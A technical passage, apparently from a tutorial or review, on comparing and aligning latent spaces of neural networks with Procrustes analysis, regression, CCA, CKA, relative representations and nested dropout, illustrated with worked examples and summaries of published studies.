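For the perturbed example, c is 0.85, which lowers the error from 0.58 to 0.26. The value of c depends on both the relative size of the two clouds and how well they match. A poor match makes the singular values small, which lowers c and shrinks the badly matched member towards the origin.

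Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, avoid this by giving each centred matrix a norm of 1 before alignment. They then measure the mismatch as an angle,

θ = arccos[(σ₁ + … + σ_d) / (‖X‖‖Y‖)],

which is 9.2 degrees for the perturbed example. The angle is the same whichever model is the target. It also satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance from one model to another is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The unscaled distance, the minimum of ‖XR − Y‖, has both properties too. The fit of an ordinary linear regression does not, since predicting X from Y can work better than predicting Y from X.

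Weights let some inputs count more than others. If input i has weight wᵢ, the method subtracts weighted means and replaces M with XᵀWY, where W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Giving input 1 a weight of zero in the perturbed example would recover the 45-degree turn exactly. A researcher could reduce the weight of inputs that a model encodes with high uncertainty, or of a group overrepresented in the sample.

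### Should reflections count?

The matrix UVᵀ may contain a reflection, in which case its determinant is −1. That would be wrong for molecules, because a molecule and its mirror image can be chemically different. The Kabsch algorithm, which Wolfgang Kabsch published in 1976 for aligning sets of points such as the atoms of a molecule, therefore allows only rotations. Its solution is

R = UDVᵀ, with D = diag(1, …, 1, det(UVᵀ)).

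If UVᵀ is already a rotation, D changes nothing. Otherwise, D reverses the direction with the smallest singular value, σ_d, because reversing that direction adds the least error. Lawrence and colleagues' proof implies that this correction adds 4σ_d to the squared error. For example, if a member's latent space is A's with the second axis flipped, the singular values are again 8 and 2. Ordinary Procrustes then has a squared error of zero, while the best rotation has a squared error of 8.

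Separately trained networks normally have no preferred handedness. If a random orthogonal map relates two models' latent spaces, it includes a reflection half the time. Forbidding reflections would then create a mismatch between models that agree.

Some comparisons within a single network do require rotations only. In *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) study how a network's features turn as its input moves around a small loop. At each step, they align the features near one point of the loop with those near the next, giving nearby examples more weight. As the loop shrinks, the total turn should approach zero, but a reflection at any step would make the total jump.

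### Different numbers of coordinates

If the source has fewer latent coordinates than the target, one can add columns of zeros to X until the widths match. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) notes that this preserves all distances, so the usual solution applies in the larger space. The rows of R that multiply the added zeros don't affect the result, and dropping them leaves a rectangular map with orthonormal rows. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses such a map to connect models with different architectures.

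If the source has more coordinates than the target, the zeros go in Y instead. The error then includes any of the source's variation that falls in the added dimensions. Williams and colleagues also mention using PCA to reduce both models to the same number of dimensions. This removes the extra variation before alignment, so it doesn't add to the error.

### When the best map is not unique

Weisstein notes that R is unique if M is nonsingular, meaning that all its singular values are positive. Equal singular values leave some freedom in choosing U and V, but Schönemann showed that the product UVᵀ stays the same.

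A zero singular value means that some direction in the source has no counterpart in the target, at least on these inputs. If k singular values are zero, any k × k orthogonal map between the unmatched directions gives the same total error. When k = 1, R can send the unmatched source direction to either of two opposite directions in the target.

Schönemann's numerical example has this ambiguity. His four source points lie on the first axis, at 0.9, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.9, and their targets lie on a 45-degree line, at (0.6, 0.6), (0.4, 0.4), (−0.4, −0.4) and (−0.6, −0.6). The source does not vary along its second axis, so the singular values are 2.21 and 0. Schönemann describes the solution as a 45-degree rotation, but the matrix he printed, with rows (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), is a reflection. Changing the signs in the second row gives a rotation with the same squared error, about 0.008.

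In trained models, singular values are usually small instead of exactly zero. The formula then returns a single answer, but noise may determine part of it. *Perturbation bounds on the polar decomposition* gives a limit on how much R can change when M changes slightly. For small changes the limit is about

2‖ΔM‖ / (σ_{d−1} + σ_d),

where ΔM is the change in M. The two smallest singular values appear together because a rotation acts in a plane. If only one direction is weak, the stronger direction in each plane holds it in place, and noise can do little more than reverse its sign. Two weak directions can rotate freely into each other. (The limit requires ΔM to be smaller than σ_d, which rules out a reversal.)

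Forbidding reflections creates another kind of instability, which Soderkvist (1993) analysed in *Perturbation Analysis of the Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*. If a two-dimensional cloud of points has equal variance in every direction and the target is its mirror image, M has two equal, nonzero singular values, but every rotation fits equally badly.

A small singular value can have two causes. The direction may hardly vary, as with the uninformative coordinates of a VAE. If four of ten coordinates are like this in both models, a 4 × 4 block of the map is essentially arbitrary, but the aligned points barely depend on it. Or both models may vary a lot in directions unrelated to each other, and then an arbitrary rotation of those directions moves the aligned points a long way without affecting the total error. Comparing the singular values with the variance in each direction distinguishes the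 two cases.

### The target decides what the axes mean

Procrustes analysis makes the axes of two latent spaces comparable, but it doesn't make them meaningful. Suppose that A's first coordinate is temperature and its second is humidity. Aligning C with A gives C the same two axes. Aligning A with C also gives an error of zero, but the first axis of the common frame is then 0.71 times temperature minus 0.71 times humidity. We can't use the error to choose the better frame, because rotating both clouds together doesn't change any distance between them. Interpreting the axes requires evidence about the target.

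*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses Procrustes analysis to compare faces across two face-recognition networks. It uses training samples to learn a map from one network's outputs into the other's space. This comparison requires corresponding vectors, but it does not require naming the axes.

The axes of a latent space can be arbitrary even when the true positions are known. Cerioli and Cerioli (2026), in *Inferring Latent Geometries in Weighted Spatio-Functional Networks*, infer hidden positions for the nodes of a network, such as neurons or airports, from the strength of their connections. In tests on artificial networks, they use Procrustes to align the inferred positions with the ones that generated the data. But their model uses only the distances between positions, so the true axes are as arbitrary as the inferred ones.

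After alignment, the source model's decoder still takes the old coordinates as input, so a point y in the target's frame must first be mapped back with (y − ȳ)Rᵀ + x̄, where x̄ and ȳ are the original source and target means. If the source is a VAE, alignment also changes the covariance Σ of each input's latent distribution to RᵀΣR, so keeping only the variance along each aligned axis would usually discard part of the model's uncertainty.

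### Autoencoders trained on airflow

Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino used Procrustes analysis to compare latent spaces with known physical quantities in *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (October 2026). They trained ordinary convolutional autoencoders to reconstruct the air pressure or flow around wing sections (airfoils), with no physical labels and a penalty on the encoder's squared weights. They trained four times on each database, each time with different random weights and a different random choice of data.

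The main comparisons used two latent coordinates and three databases:

- Thin airfoils: 55 pressure curves from a simplified linear theory, covering five degrees of camber (the curvature of the airfoil) and angles of attack from 0 to 10 degrees.
- A Joukowski airfoil, whose ideal flow has an exact mathematical solution, at every whole angle from 0 to 90 degrees.
- Simulated turbulent flows: 124 cases around four airfoils of different thickness at angles up to 30 degrees, including stall, where the airflow separates and lift drops.

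The target Y was a table of two physical quantities for each case, such as the angle and the camber. After centring, the researchers measured the mismatch as

E_P = ‖XR − Y‖ / ‖Y‖.

E_A is a second error, computed in the same way but with any linear map allowed in place of R. The table gives the range over the four trainings.

| Database | Target quantities | E_P | E_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin airfoils | Angle and camber | 0.16–0.35 | 0.0001–0.003 |
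| Joukowski airfoil | Angle and lift | 0.10–0.16 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Turbulent flows | Angle and lift | 0.68–0.74 | 0.35–0.44 |
| Turbulent flows | Angle and drag | 0.41–0.46 | 0.30–0.37 |

E_P is a ratio of lengths, so its square is the fraction of the target's squared size that remains unmatched. This fraction is 3 to 12 per cent for thin airfoils. For turbulent flows, it is about half when the target is angle and lift, and 16 to 21 per cent when the target is angle and drag. Tognaccini and colleagues conclude that the latent spaces encode the physical quantities almost linearly in the simple cases, but are not rotated copies of the physical frame.

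The values of E_P are hard to interpret on their own. The published formula has no scale factor, so a cloud with exactly the right shape but only 80 per cent of the right size would have an E_P of 0.20. The physical frame is also partly a matter of convention, because angle and camber have no common unit and the researchers give each physical quantity a variance of 1. A different choice would stretch the target along one axis and change E_P, even with the same autoencoders. Since nothing fixes the relative lengths of the target's axes, there is little reason to expect a rotation to be enough.

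Tognaccini and colleagues align each training with the physical frame, not with the other trainings, but the triangle inequality still bounds the distance between any two trainings. For thin airfoils, the first two trainings have E_P values of 0.163 and 0.353, so the distance between their latent clouds after the best rotation must be between 0.19 and 0.52 times the target's size. These two trainings are therefore not rotated copies of each other, at least at the scale used for the comparison.

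*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares pairs of image autoencoders that differ only in their seed. The latent spaces had 500 coordinates each, and the maps between them were fitted on 1,000 paired inputs. On MNIST digits, the cosine similarity between translated and actual codes was 0.90 with an orthogonal map and 0.94 with an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). The affine map also did better on every other dataset tested.

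Two further experiments by Tognaccini and colleagues did not depend on finding a rotation. In one, they trained 100 autoencoders of varying design, each with a single latent coordinate, on the Joukowski pressure fields. An orthogonal map could therefore only keep or reverse the coordinate's sign. After normalisation, the median coordinate closely followed the lowest pressure in the flow instead of the angle that generated the data. The first component of PCA did the same, which suggests that the pattern came from how variance was distributed in the data and not from anything specific to autoencoders.

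The other experiment trained autoencoders in stages to give one axis a fixed role. The first autoencoder learned two coordinates from flows without friction. The second learned a third coordinate from flows with and without friction, while an added loss term kept the first two at their earlier values. At zero angle of attack, the size of the third coordinate was roughly proportional to Re^(−0.25), where Re is the Reynolds number, which is higher when friction matters less. Setting this coordinate to zero made the decoder produce a frictionless flow. The researchers caution that the exponent may not be unique, because training sets the coordinate's scale.

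## What if a rotation is not enough?

An orthogonal map can't stretch or shear a latent space, so it can't fully align two members that hold the same information at different relative scales. Suppose member D gives the four inputs of the running example the same coordinates as A, except that the second coordinate is three times as large. D's decoder divides that coordinate by three before applying A's decoder, so the two members give identical outputs.

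| Input | A | D | D after the best rotation and scaling | D after regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.08, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 1.62) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−1.08, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −3) | (0, −1.62) | (0, −1) |

No rotation improves the match, so Procrustes analysis leaves a squared error of 8. Multiplying all of D by 0.54 reduces the error to 2.46, but the first axis is now too short and the second is still too long, because the two axes need different factors.

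Linear regression removes the condition that the map be orthogonal. It finds the matrix T that minimises

‖XT − Y‖², which is T = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

if no coordinate of the source X is a linear combination of the others. With D as the source and A as the target, T keeps the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the error is zero. (An affine map also adds a shift, but centring both clouds first makes that unnecessary.)

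Despite this perfect fit, inputs 2 and 4 are the closest pair in A and the furthest apart in D, so the two members would have different nearest neighbours and different clusters. This matters to a researcher who wants to know which inputs the members place close together, but not to one who wants to know whether they hold the same information. Widening the class of maps always involves the same trade-off, because it reduces the mismatch partly by letting the map undo differences that the comparison may have been meant to detect.

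### Regression has a direction

The usual score for a regression is the fraction of the target's variance that it reproduces,

R² = 1 − ‖XT − Y‖² / ‖Y‖².

Any invertible linear change to the source leaves R² the same, because refitting T compensates for it. Stretching one of the target's axes changes R², because errors along that axis then count for more. Among linear changes to the target, only rotations and uniform scaling leave R² the same.

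Swapping the source and target can also change R². Suppose member E has a single latent coordinate, equal to A's first. Predicting E from A gives an R² of 1, while predicting A from E gives 0.8, because A's second axis holds a fifth of its variance and E has no information about it. Neither value alone measures how similar the members are, but together they show that A contains everything in E, while E lacks part of A.

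### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two models symmetrically by transforming both. DuPre and Poline (2019), in *An overview of functional alignment in artificial and biological neural networks*, write it as a relative of Procrustes analysis. CCA chooses matrices P and Q to minimise

‖XP − YQ‖², subject to PᵀXᵀXP = I and QᵀYᵀYQ = I.

Canonical correlation analysis amounts to whitening both latent spaces and then applying Procrustes analysis. The singular values from the Procrustes step are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, and so on, and the usual score is their mean or the mean of their squares.

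An invertible linear change to either model's coordinates leaves these correlations unchanged, so A and D score 1. A and E also score 1, because CCA computes only as many correlations as the smaller model has coordinates, which leaves A's extra axis out of the comparison.

Whitening also gives every direction equal weight, however little variance it holds. Suppose two models have ten coordinates each, agree perfectly on two directions that hold 99 per cent of the variance, and are unrelated on the other eight. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.2, while regression gives an R² of 0.99. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* shows that R² averages the same squared correlations but weights each in proportion to the target's variance along that direction.

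Several variants of CCA reduce the influence of weak directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the principal components with the least variance. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to canonical directions that account for more of one model's original coordinates. Regularised CCA penalises large entries in P and Q. These changes make the results more stable, but SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA are no longer invariant to every invertible linear map. DuPre and Poline warn that CCA will align noise shared by both datasets as readily as signal. In an ensemble, a camera fault that appears in the paired images could be one source of such noise.

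*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves a limit on similarity scores that ignore invertible linear maps. If the inputs' codes are linearly independent, which requires at least as many coordinates as inputs, an invertible linear map can turn them into any other linearly independent set of codes. The score is then the same for all such representations and carries no information about the model. Scores that ignore only orthogonal maps avoid this problem, because orthogonal maps preserve the distances between codes.

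### Nonlinear maps

A nonlinear alignment replaces XT with h(X), where h is usually a small neural network trained to minimise the same squared distance. If h is flexible enough, it can undo any smooth bending of the latent space. A perfect match then shows only that inputs with the same code in the source also have the same code in the target.

Lähner and Moeller (2024), in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, compared rigid, linear and nonlinear maps between autoencoders trained separately on MNIST digits. Their nonlinear map was a three-layer ReLU network. They encoded test images with one autoencoder, mapped the codes into the other's latent space, and measured the second decoder's reconstruction error. The table also gives the error without any transfer, and its last column shows the best result from three network sizes.

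| Latent coordinates | Paired inputs | No transfer | Rigid | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All training images | 0.646 | 0.899 | 0.795 | 0.704 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.646 | 0.889 | 0.810 | 0.889 |
| 10 | All training images | 0.514 | 0.704 | 0.549 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.554 | 0.795 |
| 50 | All training images | 0.476 | 0.536 | 0.485 | 0.486 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.476 | 0.542 | 0.490 | 0.639 |

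With few paired inputs, the nonlinear map fitted the pairs but failed on new images, while the linear map lost little accuracy. Lähner and Moeller conclude that linear maps work best, but their figures suggest an exception for very small latent spaces. With two coordinates and plenty of pairs, the nonlinear map was clearly better, so the latent spaces of those autoencoders differed by more than a linear map.

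The advantage of linear over rigid maps is harder to interpret. The rigid maps could rotate, reflect and shift but not rescale, so part of the advantage may come from a difference in overall size, which a single scale factor would fix. The rigid results also varied widely between pairs. With 50 coordinates, one autoencoder transferred badly to all the others and raised the average.

For two different architectures trained on pictures of clothing, a linear map reduced the error much more than a rigid one (from 1.81 to 0.24 in one case). But the remaining error was still 2.6 to 3.3 times the receiving decoder's error on its own codes.

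### When an orthogonal map is nearly as good

Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, reached a different conclusion for large pretrained encoders. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output, then tested it on codes from a different encoder. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 0.95 with the original encoder and 0.16 with untranslated codes from another. Translating the codes with an orthogonal map raised accuracy to 0.93, compared with 0.92 for an affine map and 0.88 for least-squares regression.

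Regression probably did worse because it overfit. The number of paired inputs was close to the number of coordinates, so a least-squares map could reproduce nearly all the noise in the pairs. Maiorca and colleagues fitted the affine map by gradient descent, which may have stopped before it reproduced that much noise.

Before fitting, they scaled every coordinate to a variance of 1, so the full translation could stretch individual axes even when its central step was orthogonal. In a second version, they rescaled only the length of each code. The orthogonal map then reached 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and lost at most 0.03 on the other image datasets, which suggests that stretching the axes contributed little.

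*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* reports MNIST figures for autoencoders that favour an affine map. Other work reports the same figures and infers that the true class of maps is wider than the orthogonal one. However, the reconstructed images hardly differed. On CIFAR-10, the error was 0.05 with the affine map and 0.06 with the orthogonal one.

Success at a task is only indirect evidence of similarity. In a test on news articles with photographs, some classifiers trained on image codes did better with translated text codes than with image codes, because the text encoders captured more information about the topic.

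### Three maps across many vision models

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) applies linear regression, Procrustes analysis and unit matching to the same dozens of vision models, covering thousands of pairs of layers. The main comparisons use two seeds each of four convolutional networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19), trained on labelled images from ImageNet or CIFAR-100. For layers of unequal width, the study replaces one-to-one matching with the soft matching of Khosla and Williams.

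A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in an image. To keep the calculation manageable, Kapoor and colleagues took one value per filter, from the centre of the image. A random position gave much the same results. They fitted each map on four fifths of the inputs, tested it on the rest, and scored it by the correlation between mapped and actual activations. For regression, they averaged the scores from the two directions.

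Linear maps scored highest, Procrustes scored almost as high, and permutations scored lower. A rotation or reflection therefore removes most of the difference between seeds that a linear map can remove. Because the scores come from held-out inputs, overfitting lowers the linear score and could hide some of the benefit of stretching.

All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. But training raised the mean Procrustes score more in the deeper half of the network, by 494 per cent over untrained networks, compared with 145 per cent in the first half. Early layers corresponded best to early layers in other architectures, and late layers to late ones, under both Procrustes and soft matching.

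They also repeated Khosla and Williams's test, rotating one network's activations before matching the units. The table gives the lowest and highest permutation scores across each network's layers.

| Network | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the change for ResNet18 as a drop of about 10 to 202 per cent. A positive score cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so the percentages must be relative to the rotated score. In the most sensitive layer, then, the original axes scored about three times as high as the rotated ones. The units of these networks do recur, but scores of 0.2 or 0.3 in the worst layers are too low to support comparing individual units there.

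In vision transformers, by contrast, rotating the activations made no detectable difference to the permutation scores, and Procrustes stayed close to the linear score. This is as expected, because the analysis used the running vector that collects information about the whole image, which is part of the residual stream, and the stream is free to rotate. Two seeds of the language model Pythia-160M also had Procrustes scores close to their linear scores, consistent with the small gap that Nelson and colleagues measured for the same model. Unlike in the vision models, alignment between the two seeds did not decline with depth.

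Procrustes doesn't always do almost as well as regression. In the same comparison on brain scans from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images, regression aligned activity in the visual cortex much better than Procrustes did, and Procrustes was hardly better than soft matching. People's brains may differ by more than a rotation, or the researchers may have drawn the boundaries of the brain regions inconsistently.

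**Training time.** Kapoor and colleagues compared the vision networks after each of the first ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Nearly all the alignment appeared in the first epoch, well before accuracy levelled off. They conclude that the architecture and the statistics of the images drive the alignment more than the final solution to the task does. A network trained without labels showed the same pattern, which supports this view. But one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million images, so the networks had learned much of the task by then. The study did not measure when within the epoch the alignment arose. The scores may also miss small later changes that matter for the task. In the language models, alignment peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, although predictions kept improving up to 300 billion.

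**Changes of input.** The same study also tested the ImageNet networks on 17 altered datasets, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy images and photographs with swapped textures. Early layers stayed about as well aligned as on ordinary photographs, while later layers diverged, most of all on the datasets where the networks classified worst. An alignment that works on familiar inputs may therefore fail on unusual ones, which is often where scientists most want an ensemble's predictions.

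### What SEMASIA adds

*SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) provides the latent coordinates of 1,697 pretrained vision models on eight image datasets. Each image has the same identifier in every model's table, so researchers can match any two models' coordinates image by image and test alignment methods without running the models.

In a first test on a few pairs of models, Pandolfo and colleagues compared least-squares regression with CCA and with a map built from cluster centres, varying how many dimensions each map kept. Regression gave lower error and higher classification accuracy for every pair and at every number of dimensions.

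When both maps keep all dimensions, regression and CCA use the same canonical directions. Regression has the advantage because it multiplies each direction by its correlation ρ, while CCA leaves it unscaled. In whitened units, the squared error along a direction is 1 − ρ² for regression and 2 − 2ρ for CCA. At ρ = 0.5 these are 0.75 and 1, so CCA predicts no better than the mean. This is a reason to prefer regression for translating codes, but it doesn't show that CCA misidentifies what the models share. The test also left out Procrustes, so we can't tell from it whether these models differ by more than a rotation. The collection would allow that comparison on a far larger scale than earlier studies.

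### Aligning without paired inputs

All these methods need inputs that both models have encoded. When privacy rules or lost data make that impossible, we may still be able to align the two sets of latent vectors by comparing their shapes.

Lähner and Moeller tried using only class labels, treating the average code of each digit class as a paired point. Between ten-coordinate autoencoders, this worked as well as 100 paired images for a rigid map, but much worse for a linear map, which ten points cannot determine reliably. They then repeatedly matched each code to its nearest neighbour of the same class and refitted the map, which made the results worse.

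Hyperspherical Geodesic Alignment, which Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, introduced in August 2026, uses neither pairs nor labels. It scales every code to length 1, which places both clouds on a sphere, and looks for the orthogonal map R that maximises

J(R) = (1/mn) Σᵢⱼ exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²).

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between source point i, after R rotates it, and target point j. The sum runs over all m source points and n target points, so J is high when dense regions of the two clouds overlap.

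The search starts from a random orthogonal matrix and improves it by gradient ascent. At first σ is about 4 radians, so every pair of points counts and only the broad shape of the clouds matters. The procedure then lowers σ to about 0.1, so that only close neighbours count. Many runs end in a wrong alignment, so Narayanaswamy and colleagues repeat the search from 50 starting points and keep the map with the highest J.

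The maps were tested by joining the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, and were compared with Procrustes analysis on 1,024 paired images.

| Dataset | Accuracy with pairs | Accuracy without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 31.2% |

An earlier unpaired method, Latent Functional Maps, reached only 28, 20 and 1 per cent. The new results are impressive, but the models appear to have encoded the same 1,024 images, with only the pairing withheld. Two separate samples of images would be a harder test. Small changes to the new method's settings can also have large effects on accuracy, and finding a good alignment takes about an hour. For word vectors and the image encoder CLIP, the method often still needs some known pairs.

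Symmetry limits any method of this kind. A's four points form the corners of a square when scaled to length 1, and eight orthogonal maps (four rotations and four reflections) place that square on itself. All eight give the same J, but only one matches each input with itself. If ten classes formed identical clusters at equal distances from one another, every way of pairing the classes would fit equally well. Near-symmetries can also cause errors. A large σ blurs the details that distinguish the right alignment from a wrong one, so the search may settle on a wrong one and stay there after σ falls.

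Narayanaswamy and colleagues hypothesize that symmetry plays a role, but for an exactly symmetric cloud this follows directly from the formula. The extreme case is a VAE whose codes, taken together, follow the standard normal prior. The shape of that cloud contains no information about the rotation between two members, so finding the rotation requires paired inputs or other outside information.

### Choosing the map

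A sensible starting point is a map that can undo any change to a layer's axes that leaves the model's output unchanged, because such differences between seeds are arbitrary. A more general map is justified only if it preserves the property being studied.

| Question | Map | Where it fits the model's symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same units recur? | Signed permutation, with rescaling for ReLU units | Hidden layers whose nonlinear function acts on each unit separately |
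| Do the models place the same inputs close together? | Orthogonal, with one overall scale if size is irrelevant | Residual streams; VAEs with a standard normal prior |
| Can a linear readout extract the same information from both? | Regression in both directions, or CCA | The layer before a softmax; linear bottlenecks without a weight penalty |
| Can one model's decoder use the other's codes? | The narrowest map that gives good outputs on new inputs | Any layer |

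The question being asked may require a different kind of map than the layer's symmetries suggest. Training determines the layer before a softmax only up to an invertible linear map, so a poor Procrustes fit there shows that two classifiers arrange their inputs differently, but not that they have learned different things. In a residual stream, the known symmetry is a rotation, so a large gap between the Procrustes and regression fits on held-out inputs is itself a finding, and reporting only the regression would hide it.

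## Can the need for alignment be avoided?

A researcher can avoid fitting a map between two models by comparing only quantities that stay the same when the axes change. Another way is to train the models so that their axes agree from the start.

### Coordinates measured from shared inputs

Moschella and colleagues replace an input's latent coordinates with its similarities to a fixed list of inputs, called anchors. If e(x) is the latent code of input x and a₁, …, a_m are the anchors, the relative representation of x is

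r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_m))),

where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) is the cosine of the angle between two codes. Every member uses the same anchors in the same order, so relative coordinate j means "similarity to anchor j" in all of them.

If a second member's codes are the first member's multiplied by a matrix T, the dot product of an input and an anchor becomes

(Te(x))·(Te(a)) = e(x)ᵀTᵀTe(a).

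For a rotation or reflection, TᵀT is the identity matrix, so the angles stay the same. Uniform scaling cancels when the formula divides by the lengths. Any other invertible linear map changes some angles. For example, if we add a fifth input to the running example at (1, 1) in member A and use inputs 1 and 2 as anchors, the new input's relative representation is (0.71, 0.71) in A and in the rotated copies B and C. In member D, which stretches A's second axis by a factor of three, the input lies at (1, 3) and its relative representation is (0.32, 0.95).

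Shifting the latent space changes the angles between codes, so the codes need centring before their cosines are computed. Cosines don't depend on a code's length, so inputs encoded at (1, 0) and (2, 0) have the same relative representation.

The anchors must cover the latent space. A single anchor reduces every code to one number. With d latent coordinates, d anchors with linearly independent codes are enough to determine the direction of any other code, but more can help. When Moschella and colleagues kept an image encoder fixed and trained a classifier on its relative coordinates, accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors. When they also trained the encoder, extra anchors did not always help, and some runs collapsed.

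The choice of anchors mattered less in a test on two published sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. Moschella and colleagues took 20,000 words that appear in both sets, used 300 randomly chosen words as anchors, and searched for the Word2Vec codes nearest to each word's FastText code. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the word itself always comes first, was 0.00 with the original coordinates and 0.94 with relative ones. Spreading the anchors as widely as possible also gave 0.94, while using very frequent words lowered the score to 0.84 in one version.

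Relative coordinates also make it possible to connect an encoder trained with one seed to a decoder trained with another. The table shows the average reconstruction error of autoencoders on four image datasets, with 500 anchors.

| Coordinates | Decoder with its own encoder | Decoder with another seed's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| Relative | 2.78 | 8.16 |

The exchange works far better with relative coordinates, but it still triples the error. Moschella and colleagues conclude that training with relative coordinates does not generally harm performance, but this fits their classifiers better than their autoencoders, which reconstructed images less well with relative coordinates even when each decoder used its own encoder. The classifiers' F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) fell by less than 0.2 points out of 100 on three of four image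 datasets and by 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

The method assumes that angles agree between members, which is not always true, as the linear autoencoders trained without weight decay showed. An anchor that one member encodes unusually also distorts the corresponding relative coordinate for every input.

### Scores for whole spaces

Another approach compares the distances between codes. For n inputs, each model gives an n × n table of these distances. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how well the rankings of the entries in two such tables agree.

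Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. For centred representation matrices, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives its usual, linear form as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator equals Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ), where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two models' codes for input i. CKA compares two n × n tables of dot products and equals 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. The models can have different numbers of coordinates. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that orthogonal maps and overall scaling don't change CKA or RSA because both are computed from similarities between inputs.

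The members of the running example show what the score includes.

| Member compared with A | Relation to A | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| B or C | Rotated | 1.00 |
| D | Second axis three times as long | 0.62 |
| E | First axis only | 0.97 |

E lacks a fifth of A's variance but scores 0.97, because CKA gives the directions with the most variance even more weight than regression does. D contains all of A's information but scores only 0.62. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* notes that making each model's columns orthonormal first would leave the score unaffected by any invertible linear map, so D would score 1. But this may remove a real difference. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that batch normalisation, a common step in networks, applies an invertible linear map and changes how the network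 behaves.

CKA can be high even for noise. For two matrices of independent random numbers, each with n inputs and d coordinates, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), or 0.43 with 1,000 inputs and 768 coordinates.

These scores are useful for mapping an ensemble. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics* compared recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, and plotted similar networks close together. On all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture.

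However, none of the scores describes a single axis. A and C have a CKA of 1 although no axis of one matches an axis of the other. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) scores each input separately by comparing its similarities to the other inputs in both models. This can identify inputs that the two models represent differently, but rotations don't change these scores either, so they cannot identify an axis.

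### Forcing an order during training

To compare individual axes without alignment, researchers have to change the training. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, proposed a method that gives the axes a fixed order. At each training step, nested dropout draws a random number k and sets every latent coordinate after the k-th to zero. The loss is

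E_k ‖x − g(f(x)↓k)‖²,

where f is the encoder, g is the decoder, ↓k means "keep the first k coordinates", and E_k is the average over random values of k. The first coordinate sometimes has to reconstruct the input alone, so it pays to store the most useful information there. The second coordinate then stores whatever adds most to the first, and so on.

In the running example, with decoders that preserve distances, keeping only the first coordinate leaves an error of 2 out of 10 in A, 5 in C and 8 in B. If k, the number of coordinates kept, is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the average loss is 1 for A, 2.5 for C and 4 for B. An ordinary autoencoder's loss is the same for all three models. Nested dropout has the lowest loss for A, but it doesn't fix the signs of the coordinates.

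Rippel and colleagues proved that nested dropout makes a simple autoencoder equivalent to PCA. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that this result holds when the decoder's columns are orthonormal, and extends the loss to sparse autoencoders by also keeping only the m largest feature values.

The later coordinates are hard to train because they survive in few training steps. *σ-PCA* (2023) describes the usual distribution for k, a geometric one in which the probability of k is ρ^(k−1)(1 − ρ). Coordinate i survives in a fraction ρ^(i−1) of steps. With ρ = 0.9, this is about 14 per cent for coordinate 20 and 0.6 per cent for coordinate 50. One remedy is to freeze each coordinate once it has settled and move on to the next, but this is slow when there are many coordinates.

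*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) replaces the random cuts with their average, which removes the noise from training, but reports that training still does not find the best solution efficiently when there are many coordinates. Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Variational Nested Dropout* that the distribution of k fixes the importance of each coordinate before training begins, which limits what the model can learn. Their version learns the distribution along with the weights.

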